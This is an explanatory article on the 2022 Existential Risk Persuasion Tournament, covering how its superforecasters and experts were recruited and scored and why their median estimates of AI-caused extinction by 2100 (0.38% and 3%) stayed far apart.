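# The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: its design and its estimates of AI risk

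## Why the tournament was held

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a forecasting competition about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people make predictions and how they could make better ones, ran it from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were either experts on subjects such as artificial intelligence, pandemics and nuclear war, or "superforecasters", people with a proven record of predicting world events over short periods. They estimated the probability of disasters as far off as 2100, debated their estimates in teams, and then forecast again. At the end, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. The gap between the two groups had barely narrowed, even though participants were paid to debate the questions for months.

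Nobody can check either number for most of a century, and nobody ever will if humans go extinct. FRI held the tournament to see what forecasters could offer under those conditions. It grew out of research that Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, began in the 1980s.

### Tournaments and superforecasters

In a forecasting tournament, people give numerical probabilities for events that will clearly have happened or not by a stated date, and the organisers score the forecasts after that date. Numbers are needed because forecasts made in words are too easy to defend when they turn out wrong. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) points out that "might happen" can mean anything from 10% to 90%, and that forecasters can always claim that an event nearly happened or is merely late. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*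 (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) describes how, in 1961, the US joint chiefs of staff gave the Bay of Pigs invasion about a 30% chance of success but wrote that it had "a fair chance", which President Kennedy apparently took to mean better odds.

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which in its simplest form is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Mellers and colleagues use the example of whether Bashar al-Assad would lose the Syrian presidency by the end of 2016. A forecaster who gave that a 40% chance would score (0.40 − 0)² = 0.16 if he stayed in office and (0.40 − 1)² = 0.36 if he did not. Some versions add the squared errors for both outcomes, which doubles every score. Because the error is squared, a forecaster who believes the probability is 40% gets the best expected score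 by answering 40%.

Superforecasters come from the Good Judgment Project, a team that Tetlock and Mellers helped lead in a contest sponsored by IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community. Five university teams competed between 2011 and 2015 to produce the most accurate probabilities on questions that the intelligence community chose, such as who would become president of Russia in 2012. The Good Judgment Project collected over a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers on more than 500 questions, and won by a wide margin every year. Tetlock and colleagues report that in the contest's first years, the project's best combined forecasts were on the right side of 50/50 for 86.2% of daily forecasts. They also beat the simple average of untrained people working alone by 60%.

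At the end of each year, the project put its top 2% of forecasters in elite teams. If their scores had come from luck rather than skill, they would fall back towards the average the following year. Experts the project consulted beforehand gave contradictory predictions about whether this would happen. The superforecasters stayed ahead, and in the second year the averaged forecasts of five of these twelve-person teams beat the targets IARPA had set for the fourth year.

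That is good evidence of skill, but it does not separate the forecasters' own ability from the effects of their treatment, which included a flattering label and able teammates. Tetlock and colleagues admit that they did not yet know how well others would have done with the label, or how well the superforecasters would have done without it. Mellers and colleagues found that better forecasters knew more about politics and scored higher on tests of intelligence and open-minded thinking, but the strongest single behavioural predictor of accuracy was how often people updated their forecasts. Frequent updating helps when news keeps arriving and the answer is months away, but it is less clear how much it helps on a question about 2100.

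The main reason for caution about the superforecasters' record is that it comes from short-range forecasts. Questions in the IARPA contest typically resolved within twelve months, according to *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*. Most of the Good Judgment Project's forecasts were for only one to six months ahead, according to Muehlhauser's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019). According to FRI's working paper on the XPT, the record is proven only for forecasts up to two years ahead. A forecast made in 2022 about 2100 is for 78 years ahead, or 39 times as far.

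Muehlhauser, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, looked for past forecasts of ten years or more and found he could learn very little from them. Many were too vague to judge. A 1964 forecast, for example, was that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and it is unclear whether a computer that plays chess qualifies. Most forecasters had also given no probabilities, which made it hard to tell bold guesses from safe ones, and few had much incentive to be right.

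Tetlock's earlier study, which gathered about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, included questions with horizons of up to 25 years, but when he published it in 2005 only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) examines 5-, 10- and 25-year judgments made in 1988 and 1997. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but they did not have an advantage on every subject. This modestly supports the experts' side of the XPT, but the researchers chose variables that change slowly and rarely to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success, and advanced AI may not be that kind of variable.

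### The problem with scoring extinction

In March 2022, three months before the tournament opened, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) explained why existing forecasting tournaments were inadequate for judging extinction risk. The report, published by the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, argued that forecasters improve, and outsiders learn whom to trust, when answers come back quickly, but answers about extinction risk take decades. Organisers could ask about nearer events instead, but they would need to know which of those events bear on the distant one. Few questions are both clearly relevant to extinction risk and possible to settle rigorously in time.

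The Brier score would be a poor guide to forecasts of extinction, even for a researcher willing to wait for the outcome. Suppose two forecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.1% and 3%. If humanity survives, they score 0.000001 and 0.0009. The second forecaster rated the danger thirty times as high as the first, yet the difference between their scores is about one-eightieth of what the Assad forecaster would have gained by lowering 40% to 30%. If humanity goes extinct, no one will be left to score the forecasts. Karger and colleagues list ten challenges for such a tournament, one of which is that a scoring rule may give people no reason to distinguish carefully between very small probabilities, where most of the disagreement about extinction lies.

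People may also lack the skill to tell a probability of 0.1% from one of 1%. Superforecasters can make fine distinctions between ordinary probabilities, since Mellers and colleagues found that rounding their forecasts to the nearest ten percentage points made them less accurate, but this skill may not extend to very small probabilities. Karger and colleagues proposed having participants practice estimating probabilities below 1% in simulated worlds before relying on their estimates of real ones.

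For the missing proxies they proposed a test of which early events are worth asking about. Let X be some later outcome and A an earlier event that may or may not happen. Forecasters estimate the probability of X if A happens and again if it does not. The "evidence ratio" is then

|mean p(X given A) − mean p(X given not-A)| ÷ (ε + average of the two standard deviations)

where the standard deviations measure how much forecasters disagree within each branch, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In the report's made-up example, A is an AI system scoring above 70% on a set of programming problems by 2030, and X is world economic growth of more than 15% a year by 2045. Forecasters give X a 45% chance if A happens and 10% if it does not. With a typical disagreement of ten points in each branch, the ratio would be about 3.5. Replace A with the Red Sox winning the World Series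 and X stands at 15% either way, so the ratio is zero. The measure has an obvious limit, which is that it captures what forecasters believe about the link between A and X. If they all share the same mistaken theory, a useless question will score well.

The word "persuasion" in the tournament's name comes from a proposal by Karger and colleagues to reward explanations according to how far they move other forecasters towards the truth. They argue that a bare number such as 42% frustrates people, and that policymakers will not act on a number they do not understand. If an argument moves a reader's forecast from 40% to 30% for an event that then does not happen, the reader's Brier score improves from 0.16 to 0.09, and the argument is credited with the 0.07 difference. An argument that moves forecasts the wrong way loses points. Karger and colleagues called this a hybrid forecasting-persuasion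 tournament, and Tetlock's team recruited for the XPT under that name.

Such a reward still depends on an outcome, and outcomes for 2100 are not yet known. As a substitute, Karger and colleagues favoured reciprocal scoring, which pays forecasters for how closely they predict other groups' forecasts. They regarded it as a "silver standard" to be treated warily, with real events as the gold standard.

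They also addressed the objection that such tournaments are futile because accuracy decays to chance over long periods. They argued that even fairly short-sighted forecasters can make a tournament useful if they notice early warnings and adjust in time for somebody to act. This seems right as a defence of tournaments that run continuously over one to five years, but it is a much weaker defence of a single probability about 2100, the kind of figure that made the XPT known.

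FRI also wanted to use the distant forecasts to study forecasting accuracy. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the tournament would give researchers a large set of short-, medium- and long-term forecasts by the same people. As 2024, 2030 and 2050 pass, researchers can measure whether those who did well on the near questions also did well on the far ones. Almost no such data existed in 2022.

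### Catastrophe, extinction and the median

Participants needed definitions that a stranger could apply decades later. In the XPT, a catastrophe means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The world held about eight billion people in 2022, so the threshold was roughly 800 million deaths. Karger and colleagues open their report with an imagined third world war, fought with nuclear and biological weapons, that kills at least 600 million people, about ten times the toll of the Second World War. If that war killed only 600 million, it would not count as a catastrophe.

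Extinction means that either no humans remain or the world population falls below 5,000. For the AI questions, AI has to be the cause. An AI-caused extinction would normally also meet the catastrophe threshold, so adding the two probabilities would count the same futures twice.

The tournament defined both catastrophe and extinction in terms of deaths, so its definitions are narrower than the "existential risk" in its title. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* did much to popularize that term, uses it for the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. A future in which AI systems took permanent control but left eight billion people alive could be an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition, but the tournament would count it as neither a catastrophe nor an extinction. This difference often makes comparisons between the tournament's figures and other published estimates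 unreliable.

FRI mainly summarised each group's forecasts with the median, which is the middle forecast when they are ranked. Suppose five people put the chance of some disaster at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.4%, 3% and 40%. The median is 0.4%, while the mean is 8.7%, nearly all of it due to one person. If that person's forecast rose from 40% to 90%, the mean would more than double and the median would not change. This is why researchers like the median for questions where a few people give extreme answers. However, a group with a low median can still include some very worried members, and people can change their minds without changing the median.

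### Sponsors, publications and dates

In the working paper's acknowledgements, Karger and his co-authors thank the Musk Foundation and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on risks to humanity's future. Some wiki entries name a different funder, but the acknowledgements are better evidence. Open Philanthropy did not pay for the tournament, as Muehlhauser said when he recommended it to possible participants. Members of Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs commit to giving away part of their wealth, funded the separate technical report of March 2022.

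Two publications report the results. The working paper, *Forecasting Existential Risks: Evidence from a Long-Run Forecasting Tournament*, came out in July 2023 and was revised that August. It is the full record, at 754 pages, and includes the teams' summaries of the arguments. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) is the 18-page journal version, published in the *International Journal of Forecasting*. It uses the terms "specialists" and "generalists" instead of the working paper's "experts" and "superforecasters", and gives more space to the psychology of why neither group persuaded the other.

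Participants stopped updating the forecasts in both on 31 October 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. The forecasters knew of GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI had announced in 2020, and of the image generators that spread during the summer of the tournament. They had not seen a chatbot become widely used, or GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Many readers of the working paper had used ChatGPT and GPT-4 by the time it appeared.

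## Who took part and how the four stages ran

Tetlock's earlier tournaments had identified the superforecasters, but there was no comparable list of experts on threats to humanity. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), a podcast interview, Karger, FRI's research director, says his team had no good definition of an expert. They had to decide whom to invite, whom to accept and what each person was an expert on, and these decisions affect how far the experts' forecasts can be generalised.

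### How FRI found its experts

In the spring of 2022 the team contacted organisations that work on existential risk, university departments, and research labs at universities and companies. They also asked professional contacts to pass the invitation on and advertised on blogs and Twitter. In the public notice, they asked for people who had studied existential risk "formally or informally" and could spare at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks, and they encouraged anyone unsure of their qualifications to apply. The request also appeared in *Open Thread 222*, one of the weekly open threads on the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, where it was addressed to readers "familiar with x-risk" (existential risk).

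According to Karger, about 500 people applied. Two analysts independently sorted the applicants by their publications and work history, and a third person resolved any disagreements after a group discussion. FRI accepted 80 experts: 32 on AI, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear weapons, 9 on climate change, and 15 "general" experts who studied long-run risks to humanity as a whole. Tetlock's team had named the first four subjects on an early sign-up form, *Expression of interest for the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*. AI had the largest group because Karger and his team wanted the number of experts on each subject to be roughly proportional to the number of questions about it.

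FRI reports domain experts separately from other experts on every question, so a nuclear specialist's forecast of AI extinction does not count towards the AI experts' median. The AI experts' 3% median for AI extinction therefore comes from at most 32 people.

According to the working paper, the experts accepted ranged from well-published AI researchers at leading labs to graduate students who had worked on synthetic biology and think-tank researchers who studied existential risk in general. In a survey of participants, 44% of the experts said they had spent more than 200 hours (about five weeks of full-time work) in the previous year working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. The other experts could still have been specialists in relevant fields, since someone can spend all year on machine learning or vaccines without regarding it as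 work on existential risk.

The experts also had much closer ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good. Many of its members treat preventing human extinction as a priority. About 42% of the experts (roughly 34 people) had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters (roughly 8). Effective altruists wrote much of the early literature on how AI might end humanity, and people convinced by it had more reason than their colleagues to spend months on a tournament about the subject. If such people were overrepresented among the applicants, the AI experts' median would overstate how worried AI researchers in general were in 2022.

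The size of this effect is hard to judge, because attending a meetup does not show what someone believed about AI. One nuclear result also fits poorly with the idea that the experts simply repeated the movement's views. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that the nuclear experts gave a 0.55% chance of extinction from nuclear war by 2100. Ord, a prominent effective altruist, had given only a 0.1% chance of existential catastrophe from nuclear war over a similar period, even though existential catastrophe is a broader category than extinction. However, the 42% figure covers all 80 experts, and the nuclear specialists may have had fewer ties to the movement than the AI specialists.

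Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the experts were in many ways a "convenience sample" of people who were interested in a four-month project, and the working paper has a similar caveat in its first appendix. The two groups in the tournament can still be compared, but the experts may not be typical, so the tournament can't support a claim as general as "AI experts think there is a 3% chance of extinction."

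### The head count

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has published two conflicting counts of the participants, both totaling 169. The working paper lists 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, FRI's introduction to a series of forum posts, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, and other FRI posts repeat those figures.

The working paper is almost certainly right. Its five groups of experts add up to 80 people, and FRI's table of AI forecasts includes 88 superforecasters, which would be impossible if only 80 had taken part. The forum posts probably swapped the two numbers. FRI also surveyed members of the public online about similar questions, but they did not take part in the debates and are not among the 169.

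### From solitary forecasts to merged teams

In the first stage, participants worked alone, entering their probabilities and writing explanations before they could see what other participants thought. On the questions about existential risk, they also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, for reciprocal scoring.

Even when working alone, participants could see other people's estimates. The background material for the AI questions listed seven earlier ones, from individual researchers and from surveys, and four of them were 5%. One participant, who put the chance of AI extinction at 22%, suspected that many others had taken Ord's estimate of 10% as the "doomer" position and did not want to look more extreme. This is a plausible guess about other people's motives. The list may well have influenced some forecasts, but not all of them were close to 5%, and the superforecasters'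 final median was 0.38%.

In the second stage, FRI put superforecasters in teams with other superforecasters, and experts in teams with experts from all the subjects in the tournament. An AI researcher might therefore have explained AI to a climate scientist and a nuclear specialist, and would have had to rely on them for their subjects. Team members read and commented on each other's reasoning, then could each revise their own forecasts and answer some further questions.

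The superforecasters and experts first met in the third stage, when FRI merged each superforecaster team with an expert team. Members could then question each other directly before forecasting again. Participants submitted individual forecasts after each round of discussion (Clancy 2024, *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*), so after weeks of discussion one member could still forecast, for example, 0.01% and another 20%.

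In the fourth stage, the merged teams stayed together and reviewed other teams' work. Karger says they examined the other teams' forecasts, and Clancy adds that they also saw the discussions. Everyone could then revise their own forecasts one last time. This let people find out whether their team had missed an argument or talked itself into an unusual position.

The order of the stages helps narrow down why someone's forecast changed. Suppose a superforecaster gave AI extinction a 0.2% chance when working alone, 0.3% after talking to other superforecasters and 1% after the teams merged. The first change cannot have come from arguing with the experts, because the superforecaster had not met them yet. The second could have come from those arguments, from the news that summer or from more time to think. Everyone went through the same stages in the same order, so there was no comparison group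 that spent those months thinking alone.

At every stage, FRI asked participants to explain their forecasts in writing. Karger puts the total at more than five million words, which his research assistants and analysts had to read and summarise. Participants communicated through comment threads on an online platform and could reply hours or days apart. One participant described their team as a dozen "mostly anonymous usernames" and never felt any connection with them. Another kept wanting to set up a chat server and calls so that the team could discuss its disagreements in depth.

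### Fifty-nine questions

The tournament had 59 questions. Everyone had to answer the ones about catastrophe and extinction from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other causes. Each person also received a random selection from a pool of 45 questions on shorter-term or more specific topics, and could choose to answer more. Some people answered all of them.

Many of the questions in the pool were about signs of danger or progress that forecasters might link to the larger risks. Forecasters were asked to predict, for example, how much developers would spend on the largest AI training run by a given year, when an AI system would have written at least three *New York Times* bestsellers with minimal human help, and when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would judge that artificial general intelligence had arrived. Some questions required several answers. One pandemic question required separate probabilities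 for 2030, 2050 and 2100 that a genetically engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within five years.

Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster, recalls that the organisers asked people to concentrate on at least 15 assigned questions during the persuasion stages and encouraged them to look at more. Answering even 15 carefully was a lot of work. A participant who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement found a note that one initial forecast about pandemics had taken about 90 minutes. At that rate, 15 questions would take more than 22 hours and all 59 almost 90 hours, before any discussion. The recruitment notice had asked for at least three hours a week, or 36 to 48 hours over the whole tournament. Clancy reports that people typically spent dozens of hours on it, so most of them could not have researched every question this thoroughly.

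McCluskey thought the organisers had tried to cover too many questions. In hindsight, he would have dropped most of them during the persuasion stages and spent the time on what divided people most about AI, such as when AI not aligned with human goals would become dangerous, and how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. This would probably have produced a better debate about AI, but it would also have given FRI far fewer of the short-range forecasts it wanted for its research on accuracy.

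### Who left before the end

Karger confirms that many more experts than superforecasters dropped out. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement cited dropout rates of 51% for the experts and 19% for the superforecasters. If those rates apply to everyone who started, about 39 experts and 72 superforecasters remained. The experts' share would then have fallen from nearly half of the participants at the start to about a third of those left to discuss the questions in the merged teams.

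The reader who cited these dropout rates suggested that joining was a more unusual decision for an expert than for a superforecaster, since superforecasters already regard forecasting tournaments as normal. Experts who agree to spend months debating existential risks with strangers may be unusually open to unorthodox ideas, and such people may also be readier to believe that AI could cause extinction. The reader proposed testing this by giving the participants a personality questionnaire and recruiting academics in unrelated fields as a comparison group. The idea is worth testing, but the dropout rates are weak evidence for it because experts may simply have had less free time.

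Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that dropout was a big problem for measuring how far people changed their minds, but that he worried much less about its effect on the overall estimates. For example, if five experts begin with forecasts of 0.5%, 1%, 3%, 8% and 20%, their median is 3%. If the two least worried experts leave and FRI ignores their forecasts, the median rises to 8%, although nobody has changed their mind. If FRI keeps each person's last forecast, the median stays at 3%.

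FRI seems to have kept the forecasts of people who left, at least for AI. Its table includes 88 of the 89 superforecasters, which is more than could have finished if 19% of them left. Keeping those forecasts protects the medians from the distortion in the example, but a "final" median can then include forecasts from people who missed some of the debate. This would affect the experts most, since about half of them left. Their median for AI may be closer to a survey of opinion than the tournament's design suggests.

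### What participants thought of each other

Alexander quotes at length from McCluskey's LessWrong account of the tournament in *The Extinction Tournament*, on Astral Codex Ten. McCluskey was more worried about AI than most superforecasters. He believed he knew as much about AI risk as any of the experts he dealt with, and he did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. It seemed to him that FRI had chosen experts who had published something respectable on one of the risks. He thought these experts would be more accurate than media pundits or politicians, "but maybe not by a large margin".

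McCluskey's account and the working paper's description of its AI experts as well-published researchers from top labs could both be true, though they seem to conflict. McCluskey said he was aware of only a small fraction of the 169 participants. AI experts made up 19% of participants, so a team of a dozen would have had about two on average, and perhaps only one by the end if AI experts left at the same rate as other experts. Most usernames were anonymous, which would also have made it hard to know who had published what. And if McCluskey was right about how FRI chose the experts, someone could have qualified as an AI expert by writing about the dangers of AI without having trained a model. His account is good evidence that at least one team debated AI without much technical knowledge, but weak evidence about the 32 AI experts as a group.

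Other participants complained about the superforecasters. One wrote after the results came out that FRI had apparently counted him as a superforecaster, although he was not one. He said that only about a third of his group joined the discussion, that it was barely better than ordinary internet argument, and that one member believed humanity could not go extinct unless God decided to end the world. A second participant had seen people give an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, even though anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050. One forecaster, asked how many future humans would ever live, had entered a number below 100. A third participant saw equally baffling answers and thought FRI had not been very strict about whom it accepted as a superforecaster.

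The last of these complaints would be the most damaging if true, because the low estimates of AI risk are interesting mainly for the track record of the people who made them. But it is based only on one person's understanding of how FRI had classified him and another's general impression. The absurd answers are a smaller problem, because a few of them barely move a median. Widespread carelessness would be more serious because it could shift the median too.

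Some participants described people who began with good intentions but ran out of energy. The participant who had spent 90 minutes on a single forecast said everything took longer than expected. Teammates usually took more than a week to give feedback, and by then this participant had forgotten the details and had to rely on notes. Other people's notes were often hasty and hard to follow. Another participant said the tournament had felt like a drag at times, but kept going out of commitment, a belief in the value of forecasting and an interest in the money. One participant responded to the complaints by saying that most of the best discussions had come in the later stages, after some of the critics had stopped paying attention.

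Karger had access to every team's threads and read them during the tournament. He told Rodriguez and Harris that some conversations were incredibly high quality, while others felt like "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". He could not say how many were of each kind, but he had seen good work from all the groups. He also argued that critics can always say a study's participants should have thought for longer, and that these participants had engaged more deeply than those in any earlier study of the same questions. Karger helped run the tournament and has an interest in defending it, but he saw far more of the discussion than any participant did, and he volunteered the comparison with children.

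Alexander had more reason to look for faults, because he put the chance of AI extinction at 33%, far above both groups' medians, but he rejected the idea that the forecasters were incompetent. Where there was plenty of past data, as with global warming or how often the World Health Organization declares an emergency, both groups used it sensibly and gave similar answers. The groups disagreed about events without precedent. Their use of past data shows that most of the forecasters could do careful work, but not how much care they took over AI. After weighing the results, Alexander lowered his estimate to between 20% and 25%, and he named McCluskey's account as the strongest reason for not lowering it further.

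## How forecasts that cannot be checked were rewarded

FRI could not pay anyone for being right about 2100, so it rewarded shorter-term and longer-term forecasts differently. Clancy reports that FRI would award prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030 once those years had passed. For later years, FRI used reciprocal scoring, according to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI results with FRI. It also offered prizes for written arguments. The reliability of the 0.38% and 3% estimates depends partly on what these rewards encouraged people to do.

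### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

A scoring rule is "proper" if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. Suppose someone believes that an event has probability p but reports f. Under the Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and outcome, that person's expected score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The forecaster cannot change p(1 − p), which comes from the uncertainty of the event itself. The remaining term is zero when f equals p and grows with the difference between them. Lower scores are better, so forecasters can expect to do best by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes 40% can expect a score of 0.24 by answering 40%, 0.28 by answering 20% and 0.40 by answering zero.

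Other rules that look just as reasonable can reward people for misreporting their beliefs. If the organisers used the distance between forecast and outcome as the penalty, without squaring it, someone who thought an event 40% likely would expect a penalty of 0.48 from answering 40% and 0.40 from answering zero. Anyone who thought an event less than 50% likely would minimise their expected penalty by answering zero.

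Paying only the top few forecasters can also undermine a proper scoring rule. Leaderboards on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, rank people by how much more accurate they were than the crowd, according to the site's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. If an organiser paid only the top five on such a list, some people would do better by gambling on extreme answers, because a good score close to everyone else's would win nothing.

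### What goes wrong with extinction

The proof that honest forecasts earn the most assumes that forecasters are paid whether or not the event happens. Nobody can be paid after human extinction, so a forecaster who cares only about money can ignore that outcome. This leaves an expected score of (1 − p)f², where p is the probability the forecaster privately assigns to extinction and f is the probability they report. Lower scores earn more, and this score is lowest when f is zero, whatever the value of p. Someone who believed the chance of extinction was 30% would still earn the most by answering zero.

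Delay would weaken the incentive even without this problem. At 5% interest, a promise in 2022 to pay $1,000 in 2100 was worth about $22, and few participants could expect to be alive to claim it.

A researcher in 2100 would not learn much from humanity's survival either. The forecaster who said 0.38% gave a 99.62% chance that AI would not cause extinction by then, and the one who said 3% gave a 97% chance. The likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly an outcome favours one forecast over the other, is 0.9962 ÷ 0.97, or about 1.03. If the researcher initially thought the two forecasts equally likely to be right, survival would raise the probability that the lower one was right from 50% to 50.7%. It would take nearly 90 such results, on independent questions, to favour the lower forecaster by ten to one, whereas extinction caused by AI would by itself favour the higher forecaster by nearly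 eight to one.

FRI's cutoff date puts extinction by 2030 among the questions scored on accuracy. If FRI applied its rule to every question, forecasters had a financial incentive to put that probability close to zero, because they could collect only if extinction did not happen. Forecasts for 2100 did not carry this incentive, since payment for them did not wait until 2100. Most questions about 2030 do not carry it either, because forecasters can collect whatever the outcome. According to FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, one such question is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists.

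### Paying people to predict each other

Karger, Monrad and colleagues, including Mellers and Tetlock, described the substitute in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), the year before the tournament. In their version, an organiser recruits forecasters with strong track records, divides them into two independent teams and asks each person to predict the other team's median forecast. The smaller the squared distance between the prediction and that median, the larger the prize. The organiser can pay as soon as both teams have answered, even if the question is about the next century.

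The idea comes from a thought experiment by the economist John Maynard Keynes, in which newspaper readers win a prize by picking the faces that other readers will find prettiest. Readers who want to win ignore their own taste and guess everyone else's. Karger and colleagues hoped to make this guessing useful by choosing carefully whose answers people had to predict. If the other team is usually right, the best way to predict its answers may be to work out the right answer.

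In the 2021 version, each person gave one number that served as both a forecast and a prediction of the other team's forecast. In the tournament, people gave the two separately. Karger and colleagues called this "shadowing" in their March 2022 report. Whenever organisers ask a question that will not resolve for years, they also ask what other forecasters will answer, so that each person gets feedback within days. Hadshar describes the same arrangement in the XPT, where the people who most closely predicted the two groups' forecasts got the best reciprocal scores.

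Hadshar describes the rule without giving a formula or the size of the prizes, so the example below is illustrative. It uses squared distance, as in the 2021 paper, and takes the final medians of 0.38% and 3% as the targets. The errors are in percentage points.

| | Own forecast | Prediction for superforecasters | Prediction for experts | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 1% | 0.5% | 5% | 0.0144 + 4 = 4.01 |
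| Forecaster B | 10% | 0.4% | 3.5% | 0.0004 + 0.25 = 0.25 |

B wins easily. B's own forecast is much further than A's from both medians, but the calculation does not use it.

The exact formula also matters, because squaring the distances makes nearly all of the reward depend on predicting the group with the higher numbers. In this example, a forecaster who predicted the experts perfectly but put the superforecasters at 0.038%, a tenth of the true figure, would have an error of only 0.12 and would beat B. A rule that compared ratios would penalize a tenfold mistake heavily at any level, so it would suit questions about tiny probabilities better.

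### Whether participants had a stake in their own forecasts

According to Hadshar, FRI did not directly reward a participant's own forecast for 2100. This encouraged honesty. Someone who thought AI had a 30% chance of causing extinction could say so and still win a prize by correctly predicting that others would give much lower estimates. Under the 2021 version, the same person would have had to choose between stating that belief and earning the prize.

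The method was less good at encouraging effort. A participant could study how superforecasters and experts tend to think, predict both groups well, and then enter a careless personal forecast. FRI reported the medians of the personal forecasts, not the predictions. The payments could still have improved the personal forecasts indirectly, because someone who researches a question to predict what careful people will say is likely to learn about the question too.

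Karger and colleagues describe an older method, "choice-matching", that does give people a stake in their own answers. Economists developed it for multiple-choice questions. Each respondent picks an answer and predicts how everyone else will answer, and their score depends partly on how good the predictions were among people who picked the same answer. If people who share a belief also tend to share a view of what others believe, a respondent who picks an answer they don't believe will be scored partly on predictions that look worse. The method also assumes, among other things, that everyone starts with the same expectations about how common each view is. That assumption would have been doubtful in a tournament that brought together superforecasters and AI researchers.

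### When honest effort pays

Rewarding forecasters for predicting each other's answers can encourage the wrong behaviour. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a large prize only if all three give the same answer. If all three answer zero, none of them can gain by changing their answer alone, because they would lose the prize. The same is true at 100 million and 500 million, so the game has three equilibria, and in two of them nobody has done the serious modelling.

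The researchers remove the bad equilibria by adding assumptions. They assume that Anna always works hard, that Bob and Charlie know somebody in the game does, that the prize is big enough to be worth the effort, and that everyone believes people who work hard will reach the same answer. Bob and Charlie then have to do the modelling to match Anna, and the only stable answer is 500 million. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, Scott Alexander explained the idea using a Schelling point, an answer that people settle on without communicating because each expects the others to choose it. He wrote that if all the teams expect the others to strive for accuracy, the stable Schelling point is the most accurate answer.

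The assumption that hard work leads everyone to the same answer is hardest to accept for AI, because superforecasters and AI experts spent months on the question and remained about a factor of eight apart. The XPT partly avoids this problem because participants predicted each group's forecasts separately and did not have to imagine a single answer that all careful people would reach. But this also weakens the link between predicting people and finding the truth, since someone can predict both groups perfectly without knowing which is right.

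A more general model in the 2021 paper drops the three fixed answers. Let θ be the true value. Each forecaster puts in effort e and receives a signal about θ that is right on average, with a variance of 1/e, so more effort brings a more precise signal. The forecaster then submits f and receives a payoff of

−α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e)

where f̄ is the average of everyone's forecasts, α is how much the forecaster cares about the truth, π is the size of the prize for matching others, and C(e) is the cost of the effort. The best answer is a weighted average of what the forecaster thinks is true and what the forecaster expects others to say. If everyone else is also reporting an honest signal, both of these equal the forecaster's own signal, so reporting it honestly is best. A bigger prize then makes people work harder, which makes the average more accurate.

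In this model, a convention unravels only if α is above zero, meaning that forecasters care at least somewhat about the truth. Suppose that everyone expects everyone else to answer 5%, perhaps because it is a familiar figure, and that a forecaster's own research points to 0.5%. If π is nine times α, the best reply is (0.5 + 9 × 5) ÷ 10, or 4.55%. If all the others have done the same research and reason the same way, the next best reply is about 4.1%, and it takes seven rounds to close half of the gap between 5% and 0.5%. A large prize for agreement can therefore keep a bad convention in place when people do not think many steps ahead.

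The figure of 5% appeared repeatedly in the XPT's background material on AI and could have served as such a convention, but neither group's final median for extinction was 5%.

The model's other weak point is its assumption that every signal is right on average. If all the forecasters have read the same misleading literature, their signals will share its error. The organiser will then pay them for agreeing, and a bigger prize will make them agree more closely on the wrong number. Karger and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work by Bo Waggoner and Yiling Chen, who found that paying people for agreement gets them to reveal the knowledge they share. This is a limitation in a tournament with specialists, because FRI invited them for knowledge that other people lacked.

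The researchers recognized that a forecaster who finds an important article in an obscure language might ignore it, assuming the other team will miss it. They replied that a large team is unlikely to miss it. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about 0.5%. For a team of a dozen, roughly the size one XPT participant described, it would be 28%. In either case, one person's discovery will not change the team's median unless that person convinces teammates that the article matters.

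They proposed other safeguards against laziness and cheating. Organisers could hide who belongs to which team so that friends cannot agree on answers, require everyone to contribute visibly to the discussion, and use more than two teams. The XPT had anonymous usernames and many teams, which would have made collusion difficult. Participants complained about silent teammates, which suggests that it was less successful at preventing laziness.

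### Two tests of the method

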